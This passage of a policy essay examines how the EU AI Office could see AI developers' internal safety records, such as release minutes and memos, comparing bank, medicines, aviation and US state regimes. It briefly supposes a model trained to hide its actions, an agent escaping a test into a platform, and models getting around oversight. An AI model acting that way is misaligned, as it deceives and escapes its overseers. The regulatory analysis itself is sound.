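Minutes of a release decision are in the lowest category, although they are among the documents developers would least like to share. They could hurt the developer in a lawsuit or a news story, but a rival or an attacker would usually learn little from them about building or breaking a model. A regulator can therefore often learn a lot about why a company released a model from documents that would do limited harm if stolen. The memo is harder to classify because its first half is technical and its second half is mostly operational.

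### Inspecting without taking copies

The Commission could avoid much of this risk by reading the memo without keeping a copy. An intruder in its network could not then steal the memo, and Regulation 1049/2001 would not apply to it, because the regulation covers only documents that an institution holds. Any notes that officials took would still fall under the regulation.

The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises. Only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may read it, although they can obtain a copy on request. The Act has no such arrangement for companies that develop models, so the Commission and a developer would have to agree on one.

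#### Reading rooms

Under a reading-room arrangement, the developer brings the memo to a supervised room, perhaps in Brussels, where officials read it without phones or cameras. This suits a few highly sensitive pages but works badly for 10,000 messages, because officials cannot run their own searches or compare the messages with other evidence at their desks. The unit has 36 people, so each day an official spends in the room leaves less time for other models.

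The Commission would also have no document to show a court if the developer later disputed what the memo said. It could keep a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a word. The fingerprint would prove whether a later copy was the same memo, but the Commission could not use it to recover the memo if the developer had deleted it. Because the AI Office cannot order a model developer to preserve documents, it should get the developer's written promise to keep the memo before agreeing to leave without a copy.

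#### The developer's premises

Officials who read the memo at the developer's offices can also talk to the people who wrote it. They could ask a tester what "sometimes" means and look at the logs the same afternoon. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a secure room at the developer's headquarters, like those governments use for classified documents.

To read documents at a developer's headquarters, AI Office officials would often have to travel to California at the Office's expense. They would also have to persuade the developer to let them in, since the Office has no right to enter a model developer's premises. The developer could end the visit when the questions became uncomfortable, and its staff would see which pages interested the officials and might guess what the Commission suspected.

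#### Secure remote environments

Officials can avoid the travel by opening the memo on a remote computer that the developer controls. Gomez and colleagues describe a setup that is cut off from other networks, disables copying, external drives and screen capture, and records everything the reader does. The developer can also limit how long officials have access and how much they can read. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Apollo could study the reasoning, but copying it in bulk was harder.

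These recordings would protect the developer by showing who had seen the memo. They would also reveal the Commission's line of inquiry, which is one reason the Commission can make developers switch off logging during model evaluations. A trusted third party could keep the recordings and release them only after a suspected leak, but that would cost money and add another organisation to secure.

The regulator also depends on the developer's tools. If the search function misses messages containing a project's code name, officials may never learn that those messages exist. They can test the search function by looking for documents they already know about, but these tests cannot catch every gap.

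#### Staged disclosure

The developer can also disclose the memo in stages. It might first send an index, then a copy with the training method redacted, and finally show officials the redacted parts if they explain why they need them. METR's review of one of OpenAI's openly released models shows how useful partial disclosure can be. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR examined how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous, and made recommendations without testing the model or seeing its weights. But METR could assess only whether the test methods were adequate.

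Staged disclosure takes time and can lead to disputes at every step. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company objecting to a request be required to suggest an alternative, and that a neutral arbitrator decide if the two sides cannot agree. They also want evaluators to be free to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. The AI Act does not provide for an arbitrator, so the Commission would have to demand the full memo and, if necessary, defend that demand in court.

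For this memo, disclosure in stages would probably work best. The AI Office would receive the two pages on the safety finding and read the two on training in a secure environment. It should read the training pages even if the first two seem complete, because the training method may have taught the model to hide its actions, and officials who saw only the finding could not tell.

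## What other regulators see of a company's internal decisions

Bank supervisors in the euro area routinely read board minutes and sometimes sit in on board meetings. Medicines regulators receive far more test data than the AI Office does, but see little of a company's internal discussion. Aviation authorities collect incident reports that they generally may not use to punish anyone. These regimes differ in what the regulator sees, whether it has to ask for it, whether it can also punish the company, and how it protects confidential information. California and New York have recently passed AI laws that give their officials much less information than any of these regulators receive.

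### Banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks directly since November 2014. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 1024/2013* (2013) sets out the ECB's powers. Like the Commission under Article 91, the ECB may demand all information necessary for its tasks, but its tasks are wider than the Commission's. It checks whether a bank follows the rules and also judges whether the bank manages its risks soundly. It can therefore ask for a strategy paper without linking the request to a suspected breach. It can also require information at regular intervals and question the bank's staff.

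A permanent team of ECB and national supervisors monitors each large bank. In 2015 these teams examined how the boards of 113 banks worked. According to the ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016), they read board papers and minutes, met senior staff and observed one or two board meetings. They concluded that the quality of debate could improve at most of the banks. Some directors received their papers too late, and some knew less than their colleagues. The teams could hardly have discovered these problems from the boards' final decisions alone.

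A draft guide from the ECB (2024) describes reading minutes and periodically attending board meetings as part of ongoing supervision. The ECB has since decided to replace the draft with a report on good practices, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*. This affects the status of the ECB's advice to banks, but not the ECB's legal right to the documents.

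Inspectors can go further than the permanent teams. Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), they may see any document within the inspection's scope, get read-only access to the relevant computer systems and demand explanations from staff of any seniority. They usually give at least five working days' notice but can arrive unannounced. They can also use a walk-through to check whether the bank follows a procedure as described. At an AI developer, an inspector could similarly follow one model through each step of its safety review.

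The ECB's rules on who leads an inspection would be harder to copy. A member of the team that permanently supervises a bank may join the inspection but may not lead it, so someone less familiar with the bank is in charge. The AI Office's small unit might struggle to provide two separate groups for each developer. Even with inspection powers like the ECB's, the AI Office would need the consent of US authorities to inspect an office in San Francisco, because the ECB inspects premises outside the EU only if the authorities there agree.

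The ECB, which reads the bank's minutes, can also fine the bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, restrict its business, remove board members and withdraw its licence. The ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics* lists fines of €10.15 million and €2.03 million against J.P. Morgan SE in February 2026 for reporting breaches. The bank had overstated its capital ratios, which kept supervisors from getting a full and accurate view of its risks, according to The Star's *ECB fines JPMorgan 12.2 mln euros over capital reporting error* (2026). The ECB counted 370 sanctioning proceedings in 2025, including those of national authorities.

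#### How supervisors keep banks' secrets

The leading case on financial supervisors' secrecy is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018). Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that ran a Ponzi scheme, and the German supervisor refused his request for audit reports, internal papers and correspondence about the firm. The court held that a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential as a whole. Information in it is confidential if it is not public and disclosing it would probably harm the company, a third party or the system of supervision.

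The Court reasoned that supervision works only if companies can trust the authorities to keep their secrets. Once information meets the test, the supervisor may release it only in the situations the law lists. That is stricter than the EU's rules on public access to documents, under which a journalist could argue that the public interest outweighs a developer's commercial interests. The supervisor's own methods can stay secret beyond the five-year limit on most business secrets.

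*Baumeister* concerned an investment firm, but EU banking law has very similar secrecy rules, and bank supervisors cannot promise absolute secrecy either. In September 2018 the European Court of Justice (2018) held that they may have to disclose secret information to protect someone's rights of defence or for use in civil or commercial proceedings. National authorities and courts have to weigh the competing interests, according to Agence Europe's *National authorities must weigh up interests related to preserving professional secrecy*.

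### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU sends the European Medicines Agency (EMA) its laboratory, animal and clinical results. EU law requires the company to include all relevant information, whether or not it favours the product, and to give details of any trials it abandoned. The application contains full reports on the clinical trials, whereas a Model Report needs only five random samples for each relevant evaluation.

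Other regulators also get involved earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies in the United States submit detailed trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing, when the risks are least understood. Because the FDA has the plan in advance, it can notice if a company later changes what it measures. AI developers don't have to send the AI Office a plan before they test a model for dangerous capabilities.

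A company can send a regulator a large file of results without showing how its own staff interpreted them. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal showed this in a 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, using documents from lawsuits over Merck's painkiller Vioxx. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment counted 34 deaths among patients who took Vioxx and 12 among those who took a placebo. In July, Merck sent the FDA a report that counted only deaths during treatment or soon after, with 29 in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group. Merck denied misleading the FDA, and both methods are legitimate, but the FDA would have learned more from seeing both analyses.

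The regulator's strongest power over a drug company is to delay approval. The company cannot sell its medicine until the Commission approves it on EMA's advice, so gaps in the evidence delay the company's income. The Commission can also suspend an approval, or fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for certain breaches, including withholding information. EMA therefore examines companies and the Commission punishes them, whereas the Commission does both under the AI Act.

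Trial reports get less protection from public disclosure than bank files. In *PTC Therapeutics* and a parallel case about a veterinary medicine made by MSD, the companies had to justify secrecy passage by passage. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) says that EMA may presume that certain kinds of document are confidential, or examine each report instead. A company must also give its reasons before EMA decides, and the two manufacturers produced their witness statements too late.

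AI developers have more to lose from a late or vague confidentiality claim than drug companies do. Patents often protect a medicine, and for some years makers of cheaper copies cannot rely on the original company's trial data to get approval. A developer that has kept a training method secret usually has no protection for it besides secrecy.

According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, new rules on medicines will apply from 2028. They could change parts of this system, but companies will still need approval before selling a medicine.

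### Aviation incident reports

Under Regulation 376/2014, an airline mechanic who discovers that they fitted a part incorrectly must report the mistake within 72 hours if it could endanger an aircraft. The airline then has another 72 hours to inform the aviation authority. If the airline finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its first analysis within 30 days and normally its final one within three months. Pilots, air traffic controllers and employees of aircraft manufacturers have similar duties, and anyone can report lesser problems voluntarily.

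In return, the EU protects the people who report. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame or liability, and must keep names out of their databases. They generally may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know of only because someone reported it. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report. These protections do not cover deliberate misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Authorities can still act on the danger itself, for example by requiring repairs.

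The AI Act has no comparable limit on the use of incident reports. Although a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, the Commission can use the facts in it to open a case. A company that reports early could therefore supply the first evidence against itself. One possible compromise, based on the aviation rules, is for the regulator to promise not to fine companies over near misses they report honestly and on time. It could still punish concealment and recklessness.

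Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. Thousands of organisations contribute to Europe's aviation database, so a report without names can be useful without identifying anyone, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If the AI Office published an anonymous account of an agent that had broken out of a test and entered a large AI platform, most readers in the industry would guess whose agent it was.

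### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers need approval before they can sell a plane, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has examined aircraft designs for decades. But Boeing kept important findings about the 737 MAX from the agency. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. Its final report, published in September 2020, shows in unusual detail how a company's internal records can differ from what its regulator knows. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and its leading Republicans did not endorse it, but many of the findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

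#### What Boeing knew

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS wrongly activated in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would react in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

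The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more work on certification and pilot training. Staff agreed to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to an existing system and to keep using the name MCAS internally. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

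In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it operate at low speeds. That March its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know about the change to MCAS. In November Forkner wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator, and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to the regulators.

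Boeing gave those messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a month before the second crash. The FAA did not receive them until October. Boeing had also learned in 2017 that a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of its 737 MAX planes. It planned to fix this in 2020 and told the FAA only after the first crash.

#### Why the FAA's access was not enough

The FAA had authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. Several of them knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the plane entered service with that weakness. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they felt undue pressure.

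This is a reason to be wary of relying on AI evaluators whose pay and careers depend on the developer. An evaluator with an employee's access may see every relevant file, but that doesn't help the regulator if the evaluator is afraid to report what the files show. The embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised would at least work for outside organisations, but they may still want the company's next contract.

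The FAA also failed to act on what it did know. In December 2018, after the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA might have decided differently if it had seen more of Boeing's internal documents, but it already had evidence of a serious risk.

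#### What followed

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. A jury acquitted one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change to MCAS. A judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

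In December 2020, Congress prohibited manufacturers' managers from interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. It also required manufacturers to give the FAA all safety-critical information about a new design, including how any system that acts without a pilot's command could fail. Under this duty, a manufacturer would have to disclose the ten-second test without being asked. A similar duty for AI would require developers to disclose an alarming early test of a model even if later tests went better.

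### California and New York

No US agency has the kind of powers over AI developers that the ECB has over banks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No EU rule clearly requires such regular reports on unreleased models. But Kwon and Casper point out that companies don't have to send the test data, detailed methods or raw incident logs behind the summary, and that nobody independently checks the summary. If a company's staff disagreed about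 a dangerous result, the summary could omit the dispute.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" internally. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could argue that a model used by 200 engineers is still an experiment.

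California exempts the summaries from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less than the AI Act's maximum fine.

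New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53 and requires similar confidential summaries. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The office will know which companies to supervise, but not which models they use internally. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

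#### Federal efforts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to propose a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December 2026, and no court seems to have struck down either act.

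The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would give the federal government much deeper access. The Department of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and developers could not release a model without complying. Kwon and Casper note that this ban would not affect a model that a company only uses internally. The bill does not appear to have become law.

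### What carries over to AI

| Regime | Internal material | Routine or on request | Power to punish | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-area banks | Board papers, minutes, internal systems, answers from staff | Both | The ECB can fine the bank or withdraw its licence | Strict, with exceptions for legal proceedings |
| EU medicines | Full trial reports, including unfavourable results | Mostly routine, before sale | The Commission can refuse approval or impose fines | Companies must justify specific redactions |
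| EU aviation incidents | Reports of mistakes and dangers, with later analysis | Routine | Little, for honest mistakes known only from a report | Authorities remove names |
| California AI law | Summaries of risk from internal use | Routine | The attorney general can sue | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York AI law, from 2027 | Similar summaries | Routine | Fines of up to $3 million | Confidential |
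| EU AI Act | Model Reports, and internal documents if necessary | Both | The Commission can impose fines or restrict a model | Confidential, with public access possible in some cases |

The banking example shows that a regulator with the power to fine a company can also read its minutes routinely. It doesn't show that directors speak as freely as they would in private, because nobody knows what the boards would have said without the ECB. Routine reading also depends on supervisors who know each company well. A safety group's minutes would mean little to an official who had never seen the tests the group was discussing.

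Bank supervisors also have clearer standards to apply. EU law defines a bank's capital ratio in detail, so the ECB could show that J.P. Morgan had calculated its ratio incorrectly. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a model's result on an ambiguous cyber test is acceptable. This makes the developer's internal reasoning more important to the AI Office, but also harder to judge, because two competent safety teams could read the same result differently without either breaking the law.

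The power to withhold a licence may be the hardest one for the AI Office to replace. If a drug company leaves out a trial, EMA can pause its assessment until the company supplies the data. An AI developer can put a model on the market the day it submits its Model Report, so the AI Office has to notice what is missing afterwards. It therefore has to use information requests and fines to get information that a medicines regulator can often get just by waiting.

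## The arguments over whether the regulator should see what the developer sees

Few people have explicitly asked for the regulator to see the same information as the developer. The closest thing to an official proposal was a requirement in the Code's first draft that the safety report match the company's internal file, which was dropped five weeks later. Since then, companies, trade associations and campaigners have mostly argued about related questions, such as access to models and the protection of secrets. Their reasons apply just as well to internal memos and minutes.

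### Why the regulator might need the developer's own file

Uuk, who supported staff-level access to models, called the information gap between providers and regulators significant. Uuk's seven recommendations concern model tests and enforcement proceedings and do not mention minutes or memos. But an outsider who needs insiders' knowledge to interpret a test score will also need it to understand a decision the insiders based on that score.

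Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal AI models with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can read monitoring data in real time. The comparison is imperfect because engineers broadly agree on what reactor temperatures are safe, and inspectors can measure the temperature. Whether a model is safe to release can't be measured this way, so staff have to judge it. An AI regulator therefore has more reason than a nuclear inspector to ask what the staff thought.

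A report written for an enforcer can also be selective without saying anything false. Boeing's staff agreed to describe the 737 MAX's flight-control software differently to outsiders than among themselves. Companies can reply that the AI Act already allows fines for misleading information and that the Code requires all relevant test results. But both rules are hard to enforce when only the internal file would reveal an omission.

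The Act regulates how carefully a company assesses risks as well as what it releases. Two companies might release equally safe models, one after careful work and the other by luck. Testing the models would not show which company had been careful, but internal records might, and that evidence could help a company as easily as hurt it.

The best argument against giving the regulator a developer's internal discussions is that it can judge a justification on its merits, much as a referee judges a scientific paper without reading the authors' emails. This works if the referee has the data and can redo the analysis. The AI Office routinely gets five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which is too few to redo the analysis. If it received all the raw results and had time to work through them, it would have less need to know what the developer's staff said about them.

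### What the companies and trade associations fear

#### Leaks

CCIA Europe thinks staff-level access goes far beyond similar EU laws and would set a "dangerous precedent". It also wanted to limit access to company secrets in an investigation file to people who need them, and to give the company more time to object. BSA warned that source code given to the Commission could end up with competitors. In a post announcing that Google would sign the Code, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, wrote that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe, as Euronews (2025) reported. In the same post, Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

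By signing, Google accepted Model Reports without commercial redactions, so its worry did not amount to refusing to show the regulator secrets. The Commission also compromised on procedure. Its draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and the Commission settled on at least 21 days, but it kept the one-week period for objecting to a disclosure.

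The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep training methods and working attack techniques out of the Commission's files where possible, but a much weaker reason to withhold the minutes of a release decision.

#### An enforcer as the reader

A tester who writes "we have not tested this properly" to a manager is asking for another week, but in a Commission case file the same sentence looks like evidence of negligence. BSA objected that companies can defend themselves only in writing, though it did not apply this argument to memos. It wanted an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in competition law, because written answers may not be enough in disputes about how a model works or how risky it is. The final regulation provides for neither, so the tester might never get to explain the sentence to the people judging it.

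A company that hands over only the documents it has to may leave the Commission with an alarming message but without the reply, the repeated test or the decision to add a safeguard. The message looks worse without that context, so sharing more documents can help the company.

#### Less frank writing

The Code's drafters gave harm to internal decision-making as one reason for dropping the requirement to match the internal file. EU law accepts a similar concern about documents written by the Commission's own staff. Under Article 8 of the July 2026 regulation, a company's right to see the evidence against it does not extend to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. A developer could fairly argue that its safety researchers need as much protection as the officials investigating them.

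One answer to the complaint about fairness is that the company is releasing a potentially dangerous model and its investigators are not. The Commission also keeps the right to disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. These points answer that complaint, but they don't address the practical worry that researchers will stop writing down their doubts.

### What central bankers did when they learned of the transcripts

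The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff taped its meetings to help prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most members learned that staff had also kept nearly word-for-word transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended this to future ones, with a five-year delay.

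Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had warned Congress that publishing transcripts of its rate-setting committee's meetings would discourage members from airing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Economists could test this because the same people had spoken first in what they thought was private and then for the record.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) compared the four years before the change with the four years after. They followed the 19 members serving at the time, counted their words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort what they said by topic. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented prepared views of the economy. In the second, they debated interest rates after Greenspan had set out a position.

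A simple comparison over time could mislead. The economy changed during those years, and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore also compared newer and more experienced members within the same meetings. They expected newcomers to react more strongly because outsiders knew less about their ability, so newcomers had more reputation to gain or lose. Their model was, in simplified form:

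speech measure = member's usual level + meeting effect + η × experience + φ × (experience × after 1993) + error

Experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Federal Reserve system. The meeting effect controls for anything that affected every member at that meeting, such as a recession. The important number is φ, which measures how the link between experience and behaviour changed after 1993. If φ is positive for questions, newcomers cut back on questions more than their experienced colleagues did.

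The interest-rate debate changed as follows.

| Per member and meeting | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a colleague with 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.4 fewer (−29%) | 0.5 fewer |
| Separate statements | 1.0 fewer (−16%) | 1.6 fewer |
| Numbers mentioned | 1.9 more (+45%) | 1.6 more |
| Words | 92 more (+30%) | No clear difference |

Members gave longer, more scripted speeches and questioned one another less. Newcomers also covered fewer topics in the debate and, relative to the veterans, became about three percentage points less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. That last result is fragile because the researchers estimated disagreement from the topics members discussed, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used an earlier record of dissent compiled by reading the transcripts.

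The prepared part of the meeting seems to have improved. Newcomers cited more data there and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to their colleagues, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. The topics they raised also better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, talked about later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none of these effects.

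The measure of influence tracks what colleagues talked about, so it cannot show whether the committee set interest rates any better. A group can also become better prepared and still miss the objection that mattered.

#### How far this applies to an AI developer

The members of the committee knew that journalists, politicians and possible employers would eventually read their words, and the study attributes their behaviour to concern about their reputations. An AI Office official who reads a tester's memo in confidence has little influence over the tester's career, especially if the company removes the tester's name. This difference suggests that confidential disclosure to a regulator would affect AI researchers less than publication affected the committee.

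The AI Office's scrutiny can lead to a fine, however, whereas a central banker could not be fined for asking a naive question. A company's lawyers may worry more about a fine than its researchers do about their reputations, and may tell the researchers what not to write. The study contains no evidence on this.

It matters which staff become less candid when their discussions may be disclosed. In a safety review, the person who knows that a test went wrong may be the junior engineer who ran it. If disclosure leads senior staff to prepare better but discourages that engineer from speaking up, the company could document its decision more thoroughly but base it on a bad test.

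AI researchers can also move a conversation elsewhere more easily than the committee could, because staff at a technology company can switch to a chat that deletes itself. Greenspan did talk to other governors privately before meetings, so some debate may be missing from the transcripts. But a check limited to the regional bank presidents, who were less likely to have such talks, produced stronger results.

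### How Google's staff limited the written record

Several US courts have examined how Google handled such chats. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and companies must preserve them once they expect a case. In litigation over its app store, Google said in October 2021 that it typically deleted chats after 24 hours. According to Courthouse News, it had not suspended the deletions when the lawsuits began, and had left employees to decide which chats to keep. In February 2023 the court ordered Google to hand over about 52,000 more chats.

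Judge James Donato's ruling that year also described training courses, often taught by lawyers, on how to write at work. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the courses included rules such as "Avoid Communicating When Angry or Tired". Employees also learned to copy lawyers into emails and label messages to try to make them legally privileged, and to be wary of "off the record" chats because a colleague could paste one into an email or document. Donato thought the apparent concern was that the company might then keep the words much longer.

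Two other judges reached similar views in the US government's cases about Google's search and advertising businesses. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes Judge Amit Mehta's surprise at "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" and Judge Leonie Brinkema's criticism of its "systematic disregard" of the rules on evidence. Donato decided that jurors could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. Edelman also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he marked emails privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential".

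In a court filing, Google defended the courses as industry-standard guidance. It said it had taught employees that marking a document privileged "does not make it so", and reminded them to avoid exaggeration and legal conclusions. Some of this is also good advice for writing a safety memo, but Google's defence does not explain why it kept deleting chats after the lawsuits began.

These cases are closer to an AI developer's situation than the central bank study is, because the fear was that opponents in court would read the records. They support the trade associations' side of the argument about candour, since they suggest that a company may keep fewer records if it expects hostile readers. But they concerned competition law, and they do not show that anyone at Google hid a safety problem.

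AI developers' staff were under pressure to avoid writing things down before the AI Office existed. Developers already face American lawsuits in which opponents can demand their emails, and testimony about OpenAI's board committee has become public through such litigation. If a researcher already keeps something out of writing because of a possible lawsuit, the AI Office doesn't change that decision. The AI Office probably adds to the pressure, but nobody has measured by how much.

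Demanding more documents could backfire if companies remain free to delete them. A developer that keeps careful notes would then expose more than one that deletes its chats every night. American judges can sanction parties for losing evidence, but the AI Office cannot even order a model developer to preserve its files. A narrow duty to keep records would help. For example, a developer could be required to keep every written objection to a release and the answer to it, while staff remained free to discuss ideas in ordinary chats.

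### How much 36 people can read

The AI Office's unit has 36 staff, less than a quarter of the number Pour Demain recommended for 2030. Christoph points out that the Commission's team for large online platforms started with more staff and years of experience with competition law.

Meta gave the Commission almost a million documents in its competition case. If all 36 people in the unit did nothing else and each read 200 documents a day, they would need about 139 working days, or more than six months, to read a million. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the unit would still be reading about one model when the next came out.

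Language models could sort and summarise the files much faster. But the supervised companies make many of the best models, and Uuk warns that regulators lose independence when they rely on such companies for computing and expertise. The Commission could run an openly released model on its own computers, although officials would still have to check any passage they based a case on.

Christoph's larger worry is that the AI Act will produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety. Collecting documents in bulk would make this worse, but requesting a short file already prepared for a company's chief executive would not, and officials might read that file faster than the Model Report. Lack of staff is therefore a reason to choose documents carefully, and in some cases to ask for the internal version first.

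### One release decision under four designs

EU law requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. A measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would work as well. The aim here is to check whether a developer has properly assessed and reduced a model's systemic risks. Whether a measure passes the test depends on how much it lets the AI Office see, as an invented case shows.

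A developer has a rule to add stronger safeguards if a model breaks into a well-defended test network in at least 10% of attempts. In testing, the model succeeds in four of 50 attempts, or 8%. But the test network crashed during 12 of the failed attempts. Two testers think those attempts should not count, which would leave four successes in 38, or 10.5%. They write a three-page memo asking for a month to repeat the test. The head of safety replies that the model itself caused some of the crashes, so they were real failures.

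Neither figure is precise, because there were so few attempts. Even by the developer's count, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%.

Meanwhile, the research team has forecast that further training will raise the success rate to 25% by the autumn. The forecast includes the training plan. In-house lawyers advise that the company can defend the 8% figure but should mention the crashes in its Model Report. They also discuss how the Commission might challenge the decision.

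The chief executive gets a 20-page file and approves the release. The file contains the 8% result with the number of crashes, a line saying that two testers "would prefer to repeat some runs", a chart from the forecast and the lawyers' conclusion, but not the memo itself.

| Document | Summary | Chief executive's file | Full records on request | Continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed test | 8%, below the limit | 8%, with 12 crashes | All 50 transcripts | Each attempt as it happens |
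| Dissenting memo | Probably nothing | One mild line | The memo and the reply | Also the drafts and the argument in chat |
| Forecast | A range of dates | The chart | The assumptions, and the training plan if relevant | Every revision |
| In-house legal advice | Nothing | The conclusion | The whole memo | The advice as lawyers write it |

#### A summary

A summary exposes almost nothing to a thief or a rival. It also gives the AI Office no reason to ask questions, since 8% is below the limit. The Model Report that the Code requires should be more informative, because an honest developer would mention the crashes in it. But the report could still leave out that two of the people who ran the test thought the model had exceeded the limit.

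A summary with the basic data might be enough for a model that succeeded in none of 500 attempts, but it is too weak to be suitable here, because the question is how to interpret the result.

#### The record put before the final decision-maker

An official who read the chief executive's file would learn about the crashes and the two testers, and could ask for the testers' memo by name. The official would then discover that the chief executive never saw the 10.5% figure, which no summary would mention. The company may have made a defensible decision through a poor process, and it could fix the process before the next release.

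The file would expose the forecast chart and probably the launch date, but it would not contain the attack transcripts or the training plan. The company has already written the file, so sharing it would take little extra work, and a small team could handle 20 pages.

There is a good case for excluding in-house legal advice from what a developer shares with the AI Office. The Commission could demand this advice but would learn little about the model from it. If the developer shared every legal memo, it might take its questions to an outside European law firm, whose advice is privileged, or stop seeking legal advice on them.

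The main danger is that companies would put less in the file. The head of safety could leave out the line about the testers and mention them in conversation instead, and Google's experience suggests that lawyers might encourage this. A chief executive who approved a powerful model on the basis of a two-page file would look careless if something went wrong, which should discourage such omissions. A duty to include written objections would discourage them further.

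This design seems the easiest to defend as proportionate for a model close to a danger threshold, because it is far more useful than a summary and only modestly intrusive. The Commission could already request one model's file under Article 91, but requiring every developer to send such files routinely would take a change to the Code or the law.

#### Full records on request

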